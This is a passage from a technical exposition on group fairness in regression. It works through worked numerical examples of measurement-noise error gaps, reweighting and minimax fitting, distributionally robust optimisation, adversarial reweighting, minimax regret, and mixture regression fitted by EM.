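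The difference between how often the model predicted the outcome in a group and how often it occurred did track the changes in accuracy. Part of this relationship is true by definition. If a model predicts the outcome for 20% of a group and only 10% have it, the model must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. Tan and colleagues suggest adding the source that reduces this difference most. Finding that source requires refitting the model with each candidate and testing it on the group, and an analyst who can do that could compare the accuracies directly.

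### Equal measurement noise, unequal errors

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, describe a problem that more data cannot fix. Even with unlimited data, the same true relationship in every group, and measurement noise of the same size for everyone, the groups' errors can differ.

Suppose an exam measures a student's knowledge, $z$, imperfectly. The exam score is $x=z+u$, where $u$ is random noise with mean zero and variance 1, and the outcome is $y=z$. There are two groups of students, one twice as large as the other, and $z$ has mean 1 and variance 0.5 in the larger group and mean 4 and variance 1 in the smaller. An analyst fits a line that predicts $y$ from $x$.

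- The overall mean of $z$ is 2. The average variance within the groups is 2/3 and the variance between the group means is 2, so the total variance is 8/3.
- The least-squares slope is the variance of $z$ divided by the variance of $x$, which is $\frac{8/3}{8/3+1}=\frac{8}{11}$. The line passes through the overall mean, so its intercept is 6/11.
- A person's residual is therefore $\frac{3}{11}(z-2)-\frac{8}{11}u$.
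- The mean residual is $\frac{3}{11}(1-2)\approx-0.27$ in the larger group and $\frac{3}{11}(4-2)\approx+0.55$ in the smaller one.
- The mean squared errors are $\frac{9}{121}(1+0.5)+\frac{64}{121}\approx0.64$ and $\frac{9}{121}(4+1)+\frac{64}{121}\approx0.90$.

The slope is below 1 because a very high score usually reflects some luck as well as knowledge, so the best guess is closer to the average. But the model uses the overall average, which is closer to the larger group's mean. It therefore underestimates the smaller group by twice as much as it overestimates the larger one.

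Replacing the slope of 8/11 with the true slope of 1 would remove the gap but make predictions worse for both groups. The prediction would then be the exam score itself, with a mean squared error of 1 for everyone.

Adding a group term works better. Each group then has its own intercept, and the shared slope depends only on the variance within the groups, so it falls to $\frac{2/3}{2/3+1}=0.4$. The predictions become $0.6+0.4x$ in the larger group and $2.4+0.4x$ in the smaller one.

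| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error without a group term | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Mean squared error with a group term | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Lowest achievable, if $z$ and $u$ are normally distributed | 0.33 | 0.50 |

In Chen and colleagues' terms, the last row is noise. It accounts for about 0.17 of the original gap of 0.26, and the remaining 0.09 is bias. The group term removes almost all the bias. Even fitting each group separately would leave the gap of 0.17.

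The improvement has a drawback for individuals. If two students know exactly the same amount and both have a true value of 2.5, the one in the larger group has an expected prediction of 1.6 and the one in the smaller group has an expected prediction of 3.4, a difference of 1.8. Without the group term, their expected predictions would be equal. Khani and Liang call this kind of difference *counterfactual loss discrepancy*, because it compares a person with a hypothetical copy of them in the other group. They acknowledge that some researchers reject such comparisons for characteristics like race, since it is unclear what changing only a person's race would mean.

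The general formulas show which groups are vulnerable. Let $\beta$ be the true slope of the outcome in $z$. Group 1 is the larger group, and $\mu_k$ and $v_k$ are the mean and variance of $z$ in group $k$. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the variance of $x$ that is measurement noise, and let $\lambda'$ be the same share calculated from the average variance within groups. In the example, $\lambda = 3/11$ and $\lambda' = 0.6$.

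| | Without a group term | With a group term |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in mean residuals | $\lambda\beta(\mu_2-\mu_1)$ | 0 |
| Gap in mean squared error, $R_2-R_1$ | $\lambda^2\beta^2\big[(v_2-v_1)+(a_1-a_2)(\mu_2-\mu_1)^2\big]$ | $\lambda'^2\beta^2(v_2-v_1)$ |
| Gap in predictions at the same true value | 0 | $\lambda'\beta(\mu_2-\mu_1)$ |

If the groups have equal sizes and variances, their squared errors are equal, but the model still underpredicts for one group and overpredicts for the other. The larger group can have the larger error if its true values vary enough.

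Better measurement would reduce these errors, whereas adding more students would not change them. If every student takes four exams and the analyst uses the average score, the variance of the measurement noise falls from 1 to 0.25. Without a group term, the two groups' mean squared errors both fall, to 0.22 and 0.25, and the gap shrinks to about a tenth of its former size. Khani and Liang also recommend repeated measurement as a way to estimate the noise and correct for it.

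The group term can cause a gap if the groups change. Suppose the smaller group's mean falls from 4 to 1, the same as the larger group's, but the college keeps using the old model. With the group term, predictions for the smaller group are 1.8 too high on average. Without it, predictions for both groups are 0.27 too high, and there is no gap. If the college keeps adding equally large batches of new data and refitting, the gap caused by the group term shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of batches.

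Khani and Liang tested the theory by adding measurement noise to the features of three real datasets and fitting linear regressions. They also left features out, which is like adding infinite noise to them. The next table shows the difference between the groups' average outcomes, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Groups | Difference in average outcome | Gap in squared error as noise increased | Gap in mean residuals, without a group term |
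|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates in 1,994 American communities | Race | 1.10 | Grew | Grew |
| Final grades of 20,798 law students | Race | 0.87 | Grew only without a group term | Grew |
| Final grades of the same law students | Sex | 0.005 | Did not grow | Did not grow |
| Final grades of 649 secondary school students | Sex | 0.26 | Did not grow | Grew |

The results fit the formulas well. White students made up 86% of the law students, and the two racial groups' grades had almost the same variance, so the gap in squared error came mainly from the difference in group size. In the formula, this gap disappeared once the model had a group term. The tests also show that adding noise widens a gap between groups that differ. They don't show how much of the original gap came from noise, because the features already contained an unknown amount of it before the experiment.

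### Bounds on the gap

*Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression* (Chi, Tian and colleagues, 2021) relates group errors to how much the groups differ in their outcomes and in their predictions. It measures these differences with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the values of one distribution have to move to turn it into the other. Let $W_Y$ be this distance between the two groups' outcomes and $W_{\hat Y}$ the distance between their predictions.

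Within group $k$, the distance between outcomes and predictions is at most $\sqrt{R_k}$. One way to turn group 1's outcomes into group 2's is to go through the predictions of both groups, so

$$W_Y\le\sqrt{R_1}+W_{\hat Y}+\sqrt{R_2} .$$

Since $(\sqrt{R_1}+\sqrt{R_2})^2\le2(R_1+R_2)$, it follows that

$$R_1+R_2\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,(W_Y-W_{\hat Y})^2\qquad\text{if }W_Y\ge W_{\hat Y} .$$

If one group has ninety people with an outcome of 0 and the other has ten with an outcome of 10, then $W_Y=10$. Giving everyone the same prediction makes $W_{\hat Y}=0$, so the two group risks must add up to at least 50. Predicting 5 for everyone achieves this minimum, while the least-squares prediction of 1 gives 82. Demographic parity also makes $W_{\hat Y}$ zero, so the same minimum applies to any model that satisfies it.

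Their other bound limits the gap itself:

$$|R_1-R_2|\;\le\;8M^2\,d+3M\,e .$$

Here $M$ is the largest absolute value that an outcome or prediction can take. The number $d$ is the total variation distance between the groups' outcome distributions, which is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any one event. The number $e$ is the difference between the groups' average predictions for people with the same actual outcome, averaged over the outcomes in whichever group gives the smaller value. Changing the model can reduce $e$ but not $d$, which depends only on the data.

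Chi and colleagues combine the bounds in a diagram with one group's risk on each axis. The lower bound on the sum of the risks is a diagonal line that every model must lie on or above. The bound on the gap confines models to the space between two parallel lines, one on each side of the line where the risks are equal. Together, the bounds leave a strip with two corners at the bottom. A method that minimises average risk moves towards the corner where the larger group has the lower risk, because that group has more weight in the average. At this corner, the gap is as large as the bounds allow.

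The diagram illustrates the incentive but doesn't prove that a gap must arise. An upper bound on a gap can't show that a gap exists, so it doesn't establish Chi and colleagues' claim that disparity is inevitable when the groups' outcome distributions differ. A model that predicts every outcome perfectly has zero error in both groups, however much their outcomes differ. The strip shows only where models could fall, and there may be none at its corners.

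The bound on the gap is also very loose. In the census income data that Chi and colleagues used, 31% of men and 11% of women earned more than $50,000, so $d$ is about 0.20. With outcomes and predictions between 0 and 1, $8M^2d$ is about 1.6. Squared error on this scale cannot exceed 1, so the bound does not rule out any possible gap.

They propose reducing $e$ by changing how a neural network processes the features. One part of the network, the encoder, turns a person's features into a new set of numbers, $Z$, and another part predicts the outcome from $Z$. A separate network, the adversary, is trained to predict the person's group from $Z$ and the actual outcome. The encoder is trained to make the outcome predictions accurate and the adversary's predictions inaccurate. If this succeeds completely, $Z$ contains no information about the group beyond what the outcome reveals, and $e$ is zero.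 The finished model does not need the group as an input.

Chi and colleagues call this version CENet. A second version, WassersteinNet, replaces the adversary's guesses with an estimate of the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' joint distributions of $Z$ and the outcome. They compared both versions on five datasets with a method that limits each group's error and another that limits the link between predictions and the sensitive attribute. Overall, their methods reduced the gap most, and on four datasets they gave the best trade-off between a small gap and a high $R^2$. On data about law students, the gap narrowed only with a large loss of predictive power. Training CENet was unstable, and on three datasets stronger penalties failed to reduce the gap.

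These results don't show that the worse-served group benefited. Chi and colleagues report the gap and the overall $R^2$, and both generally fell as the penalty increased, so at least part of the narrowing may have come from larger errors in the better-served group. One of the four favourable datasets contained simulated medical costs for only 331 women and 33 men. With 30% of the records in the test set, the men's error was calculated from about ten people.

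The method also would not help in the exam example, where a student's score is the outcome plus measurement noise unrelated to the group. Given the outcome, the score provides the adversary with no further information about the group, so $e$ is already zero and the penalty would leave the pooled fit's errors at 0.64 and 0.90. Adding a group term would lower both errors but raise $e$ to 1.8, so the penalty discourages it.

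## Refitting with more weight on the worst-served group

An analyst who wants one formula for everyone can still change how much each group counts in the fitting. Least squares weights each group's average squared error by the group's share of the data. Giving the smaller group more weight usually lowers its error and raises the larger group's. The methods below differ mainly in how the weights are set, and some work without data on who belongs to which group. If ordinary fitting already gives every group the lowest training error the model class allows, none of these methods can reduce it further.

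### Fixed weights

The simplest method multiplies each squared residual by a weight that depends on the person's group. Take the ninety people with an outcome of 0 and the ten with an outcome of 10, and suppose that we must again predict one number for all of them. If each member of the minority has weight $w$ and everyone else has weight 1, least squares gives the weighted mean,

$$\frac{10w\times10}{90+10w}.$$

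This is 1 when $w=1$, 2.5 when $w=3$ and 5 when $w=9$. A weight of 9 makes the two groups count equally, so the fit minimises $\tfrac12R_1+\tfrac12R_2$. Many analysts weight groups this way, in inverse proportion to their shares.

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. If both groups had the same true mean and a noise variance of $\sigma^2$, the ordinary mean of the 100 people would have a variance of $\sigma^2/100$. Giving ten of them a weight of 9 and the rest a weight of 1 raises the variance to $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2=\sigma^2/36$, so the weighted estimate is only as precise as an ordinary mean of 36 people.

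Inverse-share weights also depend only on a group's size, not on the model's error for that group. In Chen and colleagues' hospital data, these weights would have favoured Hispanic patients, the small group with the lowest error.

### A limit on each group's error

Another approach is to decide how much error is acceptable and let the fitting find the weights. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, study this under the name *bounded group loss*. The analyst sets a limit $\zeta_k$ for each group and solves

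$$\min_f\; R(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_k(f)\le\zeta_k\ \text{ for every group }k .$$

The next table shows the solutions for the ninety and the ten as the limit tightens. The last column gives the weight per minority member that would produce the same prediction.

| Limit on each group's risk | Prediction | Majority's risk | Minority's risk | Average risk | Equivalent weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
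| None | 1 | 1 | 81 | 9 | 1 |
| 64 | 2 | 4 | 64 | 10 | 2.25 |
| 49 | 3 | 9 | 49 | 13 | 3.9 |
| 36 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| 25 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 9 |

The first step lowers the minority's risk by 17 and raises the average risk by only 1, while the last step lowers the minority's risk by 11 and raises the average by 7. The average risk is at its minimum at the least-squares fit, so small departures from that fit barely raise it.

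The algorithm solves the problem by repeatedly running an ordinary weighted regression. Each person in group $k$ has the weight $1/n+\lambda_k/n_k$, where $\lambda_k$ is an extra weight for the group. The algorithm raises $\lambda_k$ if the group's risk is above its limit and lowers it if the risk is below, though never to less than zero.

A limit can also be impossible to meet. In the example, no single number brings both risks below 25. Agarwal and colleagues take such a failure as a sign that one should collect more data for the group or find more informative features. The model may also be too simple, as it is here, since adding a group term would bring both risks to zero. Agarwal and colleagues' experiments tested only their separate method for demographic parity, so their case for bounded group loss is theoretical.

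### Minimax fitting

Minimax fitting seeks the model with the lowest possible worst-group risk, which is the tightest limit that every group can meet. In the example, the minimax prediction is 5, which lowers the worst-group risk from 81 to 25 but raises the average risk from 9 to 25.

*Minimax Group Fairness* finds such a model with a short loop:

1. Set each group's weight $\lambda_k$ to its share of the data.
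2. Fit the model that minimises $\sum_k\lambda_kR_k$.
3. Multiply each $\lambda_k$ by $e^{\eta R_k}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number, so that the weights of badly served groups grow fastest.
4. Return to step 2, and after many rounds combine all the fitted models.

With squared errors divided by 100 and $\eta=1$, the first six fits in the example predict 1.0, 2.0, 3.1, 4.0, 4.5 and 4.7, and later fits approach 5.

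In the paper's version, the final model picks one of the fitted models at random for each prediction, so two people with the same features can get different predictions. That would be hard to justify to either of them. With squared error, the analyst can average the models' predictions instead. This never raises any group's risk compared with picking at random, because the squared error of an average prediction is at most the average of the squared errors.

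For losses between 0 and 1 and $K$ groups, the worst-group risk is guaranteed to be within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible after $\ln K/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds. For two groups and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 35 rounds. A second version, which minimises average risk subject to a limit on every group's risk, is guaranteed to reach the same precision only after about 270,000 rounds. Both guarantees require solving each weighted fit exactly. This is feasible for least squares, but no efficient method is known for minimising the number of misclassified people, so classification relies on approximations.

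The groups may overlap. A Black woman can count in the risk for Black people, the risk for women and the risk for Black women, and her weight in each fit is the sum of the weights from those three groups. This is an advantage over fitting a separate model to each group, which requires everyone to belong to exactly one group.

Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, warn that methods that alternate between fitting a model and enforcing constraints are often unstable and sensitive to their settings, especially when group sizes are unequal. They prefer to add a penalty for unfairness to the loss. Every penalty corresponds to some constraint with the same solution, but with a constraint the analyst decides the most unfairness to accept, and with a penalty the analyst decides how much accuracy to give up to reduce it.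 The penalty in this paper applies to gaps in true positive rates, not to worst-group error.

### When nobody recorded the groups

These methods require each person's group label during training. Hashimoto and colleagues avoid this with distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the average error under whichever reweighting of the population, within a set limit, makes that error largest.

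Let $p$ be the distribution of people in the population and $q$ a reweighted version of it. The ratio $q/p$ is the factor by which a person's weight changes. The chi-squared divergence measures the size of the change as the average of $(q/p-1)^2$ over the population, and the robust risk is

$$R_{\text{robust}}(f)=\max_q\ \mathbb E_q[\text{loss}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_p\big[(q/p-1)^2\big]\le r ,$$

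where $r$ is the radius. If the radius is large enough, one of the permitted reweightings puts all the weight on the members of a given group, in the proportions in which they occur. The robust risk is then at least as high as that group's risk, so a model with a low robust risk must serve the group well.

How large must the radius be for a group with share $a$? Write $p_k$ for the distribution within the group.

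- The group is part of the population, so $p\ge a\,p_k$ and the factor $p_k/p$ is at most $1/a$.
- The factor minus 1 therefore lies between $-1$ and $1/a-1$. If $a$ is at most one half, its square is at most $(1/a-1)^2$.
- An average cannot exceed the largest value, so a radius of $(1/a-1)^2$ is enough.

The radius is 81 for $a=0.1$ and 16 for $a=0.2$. It also covers every larger group, whoever its members are.

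A smaller radius of $1/a-1$ is enough. Because the factor averages 1, the divergence equals the average of $(p_k/p)^2$ minus 1, which is at most $1/a-1$. That gives 9 for $a=0.1$ and 4 for $a=0.2$. In the example, moving all the weight to the ten people multiplies their weight by 10 and everyone else's by 0, so the divergence is $0.9\times1+0.1\times81=9$. A radius of 81 also covers groups with a share of only $1/82$, or about 1.2%. An analyst who uses it to protect groups of 10% therefore also protects 1.2% of the records that may simply be wrong.

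The worst reweighting gives no weight to people whose loss is below some threshold, and weights the others in proportion to how far their loss exceeds it. With a threshold of 20, a person with a loss of 60 counts forty times as much as a person with a loss of 21. In practice, the analyst can choose the threshold and minimise the average squared excess above it, which requires only a small change to the usual training of a neural network.

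Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method in their experiment with online workers who retyped tweets. They trained simple models that predict the next word from the current one on 366,361 tweets. They used five versions of the data, with the share of tweets in African-American English ranging from 10% to 90%, and trained models on each by ordinary and by robust fitting. In the simulated long run, robust fitting raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and retention from 70% to 85%. Both fell slightly for standard American English.

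With the robust model, satisfaction was higher for African-American English than for standard English, although the method aims only to reduce the highest losses. The workers' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so part of the gain may come from which words the model completed rather than from a lower overall error.

### Groups that a simple rule can describe

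A method that follows high losses will also follow recording errors. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, reduce this problem by restricting who can receive extra weight. They train two models in turn. One predicts the outcome. The other, the adversary, takes a person's features and actual outcome and produces a number $f_i$ between 0 and 1, from which the person's weight follows:

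$$w_i=1+\frac{n f_i}{\sum_j f_j}.$$

Training adjusts the adversary so that its weights raise the weighted loss, and the first model so that its predictions lower it. Every person's weight is at least 1, so everyone still influences the fit. The adversary in the main experiments was linear, so it could raise the weight of high earners with little schooling, for instance, but could not single out forty wrong records scattered at random.

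Lahoti and colleagues compared several methods on census incomes, law students' records and criminal records used to predict reoffending. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. The next table gives the AUC of the worst-served group, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Needs recorded groups | Census incomes | Law students | Reoffending |
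|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fitting | No | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.674 |
| Inverse-share weights | Yes | 0.876 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Robust optimisation | No | 0.869 | 0.683 | 0.616 |
| Adversarial reweighting | No | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.658 |
| Penalty on gaps in false positive rates | Yes | 0.835 | 0.805 | 0.645 |

Adversarial reweighting helped the worst-served group on the first two datasets and did slightly worse than ordinary fitting on the third. Robust optimisation did much worse than ordinary fitting on two of the three, even though Lahoti and colleagues had tuned this version for the best overall AUC.

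They suggest that adversarial reweighting works when people's groups can be predicted from their features and outcomes. A linear model predicted race with 90% accuracy in the census data and 94% in the law school data, but only 61% in the criminal records. About 86% of the people in the census data are white, so a model that always predicted "white" would be nearly as accurate there.

Another possible explanation is that adversarial reweighting helped mostly by correcting an imbalance in the outcome. Only 23% of people in the census data were high earners, and the adversary gave them high weights even when the model already classified them correctly. For the smallest group, AUC was 0.875 with ordinary fitting and 0.883 with weights based on group share. It rose to 0.932 when the weights also balanced high and low earners within each group, close to the 0.942 from adversarial reweighting.

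Lahoti and colleagues also randomly reversed some of the outcomes in the census training data. They had set robust optimisation to protect groups making up at least 20% of the data. The two methods performed almost equally well until more than 20% of the outcomes were wrong, when robust optimisation's performance dropped sharply. Adversarial reweighting declined too, since neither method can distinguish a wrong prediction from a wrong record.

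### How small a protected group can be

Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*, proposed a method for protecting unknown groups. Blind Pareto fairness minimises the highest risk of any possible group that makes up at least a chosen share $\rho$ of the population. For a given model and a $\rho$ of at most one half, the group with the highest risk is the fraction $\rho$ of people with the highest losses. They proved that the number of groups does not affect the worst-group risk, so the analyst has to specify only the minimum share.

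The algorithm again alternates between raising the weights of people with high losses and refitting. It also gives everyone at least a small weight, which prevents the model from becoming less accurate for some people without helping anyone else. This can happen in Hashimoto and colleagues' robust optimisation method, where someone whose loss is below the threshold has no influence on the fit.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Martinez and colleagues proved that there is a critical share below which the best model predicts 50% for everyone. The possible groups may depend on the outcome as well as the features, and this makes the following construction possible:

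- Suppose that, among people with features $x$, a fraction $m(x)$ have the less common outcome.
- Form a group from all of these people and an equal number with the same features and the more common outcome.
- Exactly half of this group has each outcome, whatever the features, so for this group no prediction beats 50%.
- The group's share of the population is the average of $2m(x)$.

The average of $m(x)$ is also the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve, so the critical share is twice that error rate. If the best possible classifier is wrong about 15% of people, a method that protects every group with a share of 30% or less can do no better than a coin toss.

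The experiments on census incomes support this. Accuracy in each of four racial categories was between 51% and 54% with a minimum share of 15%, and between 79% and 88% with a minimum of 45%. But the three smaller categories made up 9.6%, 2.9% and 1.8% of the population. To guarantee protection for even the largest of these, the minimum share would have to be 9.6% or lower, which would make the model useless to all three. Adversarial reweighting had the same problem when Martinez and colleagues gave the adversary a larger network, because the adversary was then less restricted in which groups it could pick out.

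The method did not mainly protect racial minorities either. At a minimum share of 15%, the worst group was 89% white, compared with 86% of the population, and had a lower proportion of Black people. The group differed from the population mainly in the outcome, since about half of its members were high earners, compared with about a quarter of the population. Hashimoto and colleagues had already warned that the groups their method protects may not match those known to suffer discrimination, and they considered it unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions.

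Regression without recorded groups has a similar problem. Suppose that the ten people with an outcome of 10 do not form a group, and that everyone has the same 10% chance of an outcome of 10 and a 90% chance of 0. The data are the same as before, so robust optimisation with a radius of 9 still predicts 5. Everyone's expected squared error is then 25, compared with 9 for the least-squares prediction of 1, so the method makes the prediction worse for everyone when there is no group to protect.

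### Errors that no model can reduce

Recording the groups removes that ambiguity, but a group can still have a high error because its outcomes are hard to predict. Suppose the minority's outcomes have a mean of 10 and a noise variance of 100, while the majority's are all 0. If the prediction is $c$, the majority's risk is $c^2$ and the minority's is $(10-c)^2+100$. Minimax fitting chooses $c=10$, where both risks are 100. Raising $c$ from 9 to 10 lowers the minority's risk only from 101 to 100, but raises the majority's from 81 to 100. Minimax fitting gives the minority all the weight even though nearly all of that group's error is noise.

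A wrong record can do even more damage. In the earlier example without noise, if someone types one of the ten people's outcomes as 100 instead of 10, the group's mean becomes 19 and its variance 729. The least-squares prediction rises from 1 to 1.9, but the minimax prediction rises from 5 to 19, well above everyone's true outcome.

Part of the answer is to compare each group with what is achievable for it. If $R_k^*$ is the lowest risk that any model in the class achieves on group $k$, then *minimax regret* means choosing the model that solves

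$$\min_f\ \max_k\ \big(R_k(f)-R_k^*\big).$$

In the example with noise, $R_k^*$ is 0 for the majority and 100 for the minority. The excess errors are $c^2$ and $(10-c)^2$, so the solution is again $c = 5$, however noisy the minority's outcomes are. The algorithms need little change. In step 3 of the minimax loop, the analyst uses excess error instead of risk. In bounded group loss, each limit becomes $R_k^*$ plus a common allowance.

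Minimax regret helps less with the typing error. The group's best prediction is now 19, so minimax regret gives 9.5, which is better than 19 but still far from 5. Minimax regret also cannot distinguish a group with noisy outcomes from one with uninformative features, because both have a high $R_k^*$. The second group might benefit more from better measurements than from a different fit.

The analyst also has to estimate $R_k^*$, which is hard for a small group. In the earlier example of twenty people and ten features, a separate fit had a training error of 0.5, while the true coefficients would have an average error of 1 on the same people. If the analyst used 0.5 as the estimate, even a perfect model would seem to have an excess error of 0.5, and the loop would give this group extra weight it doesn't need.

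### Levelling down

Critics often object that fairness methods can achieve equality by making predictions worse for the better-served group without improving them for anyone, which they call *levelling down*. The objection applies most directly to methods that require equal errors. If the lowest achievable errors for the two groups are 36 and 10, as in an earlier example, this requirement rules out a model that achieves both but allows one with errors of 36 and 36.

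*Minimax Group Fairness* gives the example of models that predict which children are at risk of harm at home, where most or all of the families are disadvantaged. If errors can be equalised only by raising them for some families, the usual justification, that this takes from the better-off to help the worse-off, does not apply.

Minimax fitting is less open to this objection, because no group has a higher risk under a minimax model than under a model from the same class whose risk is equal across groups. To prove this, let $M$ be the minimax model's worst-group risk, and let $g$ be the risk that the equal-risk model has in every group. The minimax model has the lowest worst-group risk in the class, so $M \le g$. Every group's risk under the minimax model is at most $M$, and therefore at most $g$.

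However, minimising the worst-group risk alone does not rule out pointless harm. If the lowest possible worst-group risk is 36, a model with group errors of 36 and 36 achieves it just as a model with errors of 36 and 10 does. The analyst needs a second rule to choose between them, such as taking the minimax model with the lowest average risk. Bounded group loss does this automatically, and the minimum weight in blind Pareto fairness has a similar purpose.

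The comparison by Lahoti and colleagues includes some evidence of levelling down. The penalty on gaps in false positive rates narrowed those gaps, but on the census income data it also lowered the worst-served group's AUC from 0.867 to 0.835 and the overall AUC from 0.898 to 0.847. The worst-served group's AUC was also lower than under ordinary fitting on the criminal records, though it was higher on the law school data.

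Minimax fitting can still lead to much larger errors for the better-served group, as it does for the ninety people in the example. The other ten benefit, so this isn't levelling down, but whether their gain justifies the loss to the ninety is a moral question. Hashimoto and colleagues link their method to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for arranging society to benefit the worst-off, and they accept that it inherits the criticisms of his view. One criticism is that his view is extremely risk-averse, since it implies that any loss to the majority is acceptable for the smallest gain to the worst-off group.

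### Overfitting to the smallest group

All these methods rely on risks measured in the training data. According to *Minimax Group Fairness*, how much the worst-group risk can differ between the training data and new people depends mainly on the size of the smallest group. A method that puts much of its weight on that group fits the model to the least reliable part of the data.

Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, measured how much this matters in a related problem. Principal component analysis is not regression, because it has no outcome to predict. It summarises many measurements of each person with a few numbers, and its error is the part of the measurements that the summary cannot reproduce. As in a pooled fit, one summary has to serve every group. Xu and colleagues minimise

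$$R+\lambda\,\max_k\,(R_k-R_k^*).$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is the ordinary method, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches minimax regret. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, a small penalty lowers the worst group's excess error in proportion to $\lambda$ but raises the average error only in proportion to $\lambda^2$. The table for bounded group loss showed the same pattern, in that the first step raised the average error only a little and the last step raised it much more.

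In simulations with two groups, they fitted each method to a small sample and calculated its worst-group excess error in the whole population. The figures below are averages over 2,000 samples. The average error is weighted by group size.

| People in each group | Ordinary method | Mild penalty | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 and 15 | 2.85 | 2.72 | 4.13 |
| 120 and 30 | 2.08 | 1.97 | 2.20 |

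Minimax regret did worse than the ordinary method on the quantity it was supposed to minimise. The difference was much smaller when the smaller group had 30 people instead of 15. The ordinary method did similarly badly when the two groups were given equal weight in the average. With groups of 135 and 15 people, its worst-group excess error was then 4.35, so the problem is the heavy weight on 15 people, not something specific to minimax methods.

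Xu and colleagues also used activity records from 6,055 Americans who had worn a motion sensor for a week. They divided the people into four age groups, then repeatedly fitted the summary to 80% of them and tested it on the rest. On the training data, minimax regret reduced the worst group's excess error by 41.5%, compared with 39.8% for a penalty of $\lambda=0.4$. On the test data, the penalty reduced it more, by 24.9% compared with 23.3% for minimax regret. The penalty also raised the average error less, by 0.18% compared with 0.24%.

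The difference on the test data is small and comes from 30 overlapping splits of the same people, so it could easily be chance. The drop from about 40% in training to about 24% in testing is much larger and affects both methods. Even the smallest age group here had 992 people, so a regression with a group of a few dozen could lose more of its apparent gain.

An analyst can guard against this by choosing the penalty, or the limit in bounded group loss, according to worst-group error on people held out from the fit. But this choice also requires enough people from the small group. The margin of ±39% for a group of fifty is larger than most of the improvements these studies report.

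## Modelling hidden groups with mixture regression

The reweighting methods all fit one formula to everyone. When two groups follow different lines, a separate line for each would fit both better, but an analyst can fit these lines directly only if group membership was recorded. When it wasn't, mixture regression treats membership as a latent variable. It assumes that each person belongs to one of several groups, each with its own regression, and estimates the memberships and the regressions together.

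Take two groups and one predictor $x$, measured from its mean, with both lines passing through zero. The outcomes in group $k$ scatter around $\beta_kx$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and the group's share is $a_k$. Since nobody knows which group a person belongs to, the density of an outcome is a weighted sum over the groups:

$$p(y_i\mid x_i)=\sum_k a_k f_{ik},\qquad f_{ik}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y_i-\beta_kx_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

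Maximum likelihood estimates are the shares, slopes and variance that maximise the product of these densities. With a single group, taking logarithms turns this into least squares. With several groups, the logarithm contains a sum over the groups, so the problem doesn't reduce to least squares and has no direct formula for the solution.

### The EM algorithm

Either half of the answer would make the other half easy. If we knew everyone's group, we could run an ordinary regression for each group. If we knew the regressions, we could work out which group each person probably belongs to. The EM algorithm (for "expectation-maximisation") starts from a guess and alternates between the two tasks:

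- The E-step calculates the probability that person $i$ belongs to group $k$, given the current shares and slopes.
- The M-step refits each group's line to everyone's data, using these probabilities as weights, and sets each share to the average probability for that group.

In symbols,

$$w_{ik}=\frac{a_kf_{ik}}{\sum_j a_jf_{ij}},\qquad \beta_k=\frac{\sum_i w_{ik}x_iy_i}{\sum_i w_{ik}x_i^2},\qquad a_k=\frac1n\sum_i w_{ik}.$$

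Suppose the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the slopes are 1 and 3, the noise variance is 1, and a person has $x=1$ and $y=3$. The residual is 2 from the majority's line and 0 from the minority's. Without the constant that both densities share, the majority's term is $0.9\times e^{-2}\approx0.122$ and the minority's is $0.1\times1=0.1$. The probability that the person belongs to the majority is $0.122/0.222\approx0.55$. This is above one half, even though the person lies exactly on the minority's line, because the majority is nine times as large.

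At $x=0$, where the lines cross, everyone has a 90% probability of belonging to the majority, whatever their outcome. At $x=1$, a person is more likely to belong to the minority only if their outcome is above 3.1, and about 54% of minority members there have outcomes below that. The lines are further apart at $x=2$, where a person with $y=6$ has a 99.7% probability of belonging to the minority. If $x$ has a standard normal distribution, assigning everyone to their more likely group would misplace about 70% of the minority and less than 1% of the majority, even if the group shares and slopes were exactly right.

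EM does not sort people in this way. The person with $x=1$ and $y=3$ counts as 0.55 of a person in the majority's regression and 0.45 in the minority's. Here is one E-step for a dataset of only four people:

| $x$ | $y$ | Probability of belonging to the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.00 |

The M-step then gives slopes of 1.20 for the majority and 2.99 for the minority, and the minority's share rises from 0.10 to 0.37, the average of the last column. This larger share raises the third person's probability of belonging to the minority to 0.74 in the next round, which moves the majority's slope back towards 1.

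### What EM maximises

EM never lowers the likelihood. For any weights that add up to 1 for each person,

$$\sum_i\log\sum_k a_kf_{ik}\;\ge\;\sum_i\sum_k w_{ik}\log\frac{a_kf_{ik}}{w_{ik}},$$

because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The E-step picks the weights that make the two sides equal. The M-step then picks the shares and slopes that maximise the right side, and the left side must rise at least as much.

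The left side is the log-likelihood, with one term for each person. Dividing it by $n$ gives an average over everyone, so each group still counts in proportion to its size, even though a mixture doesn't require everyone to share a line.

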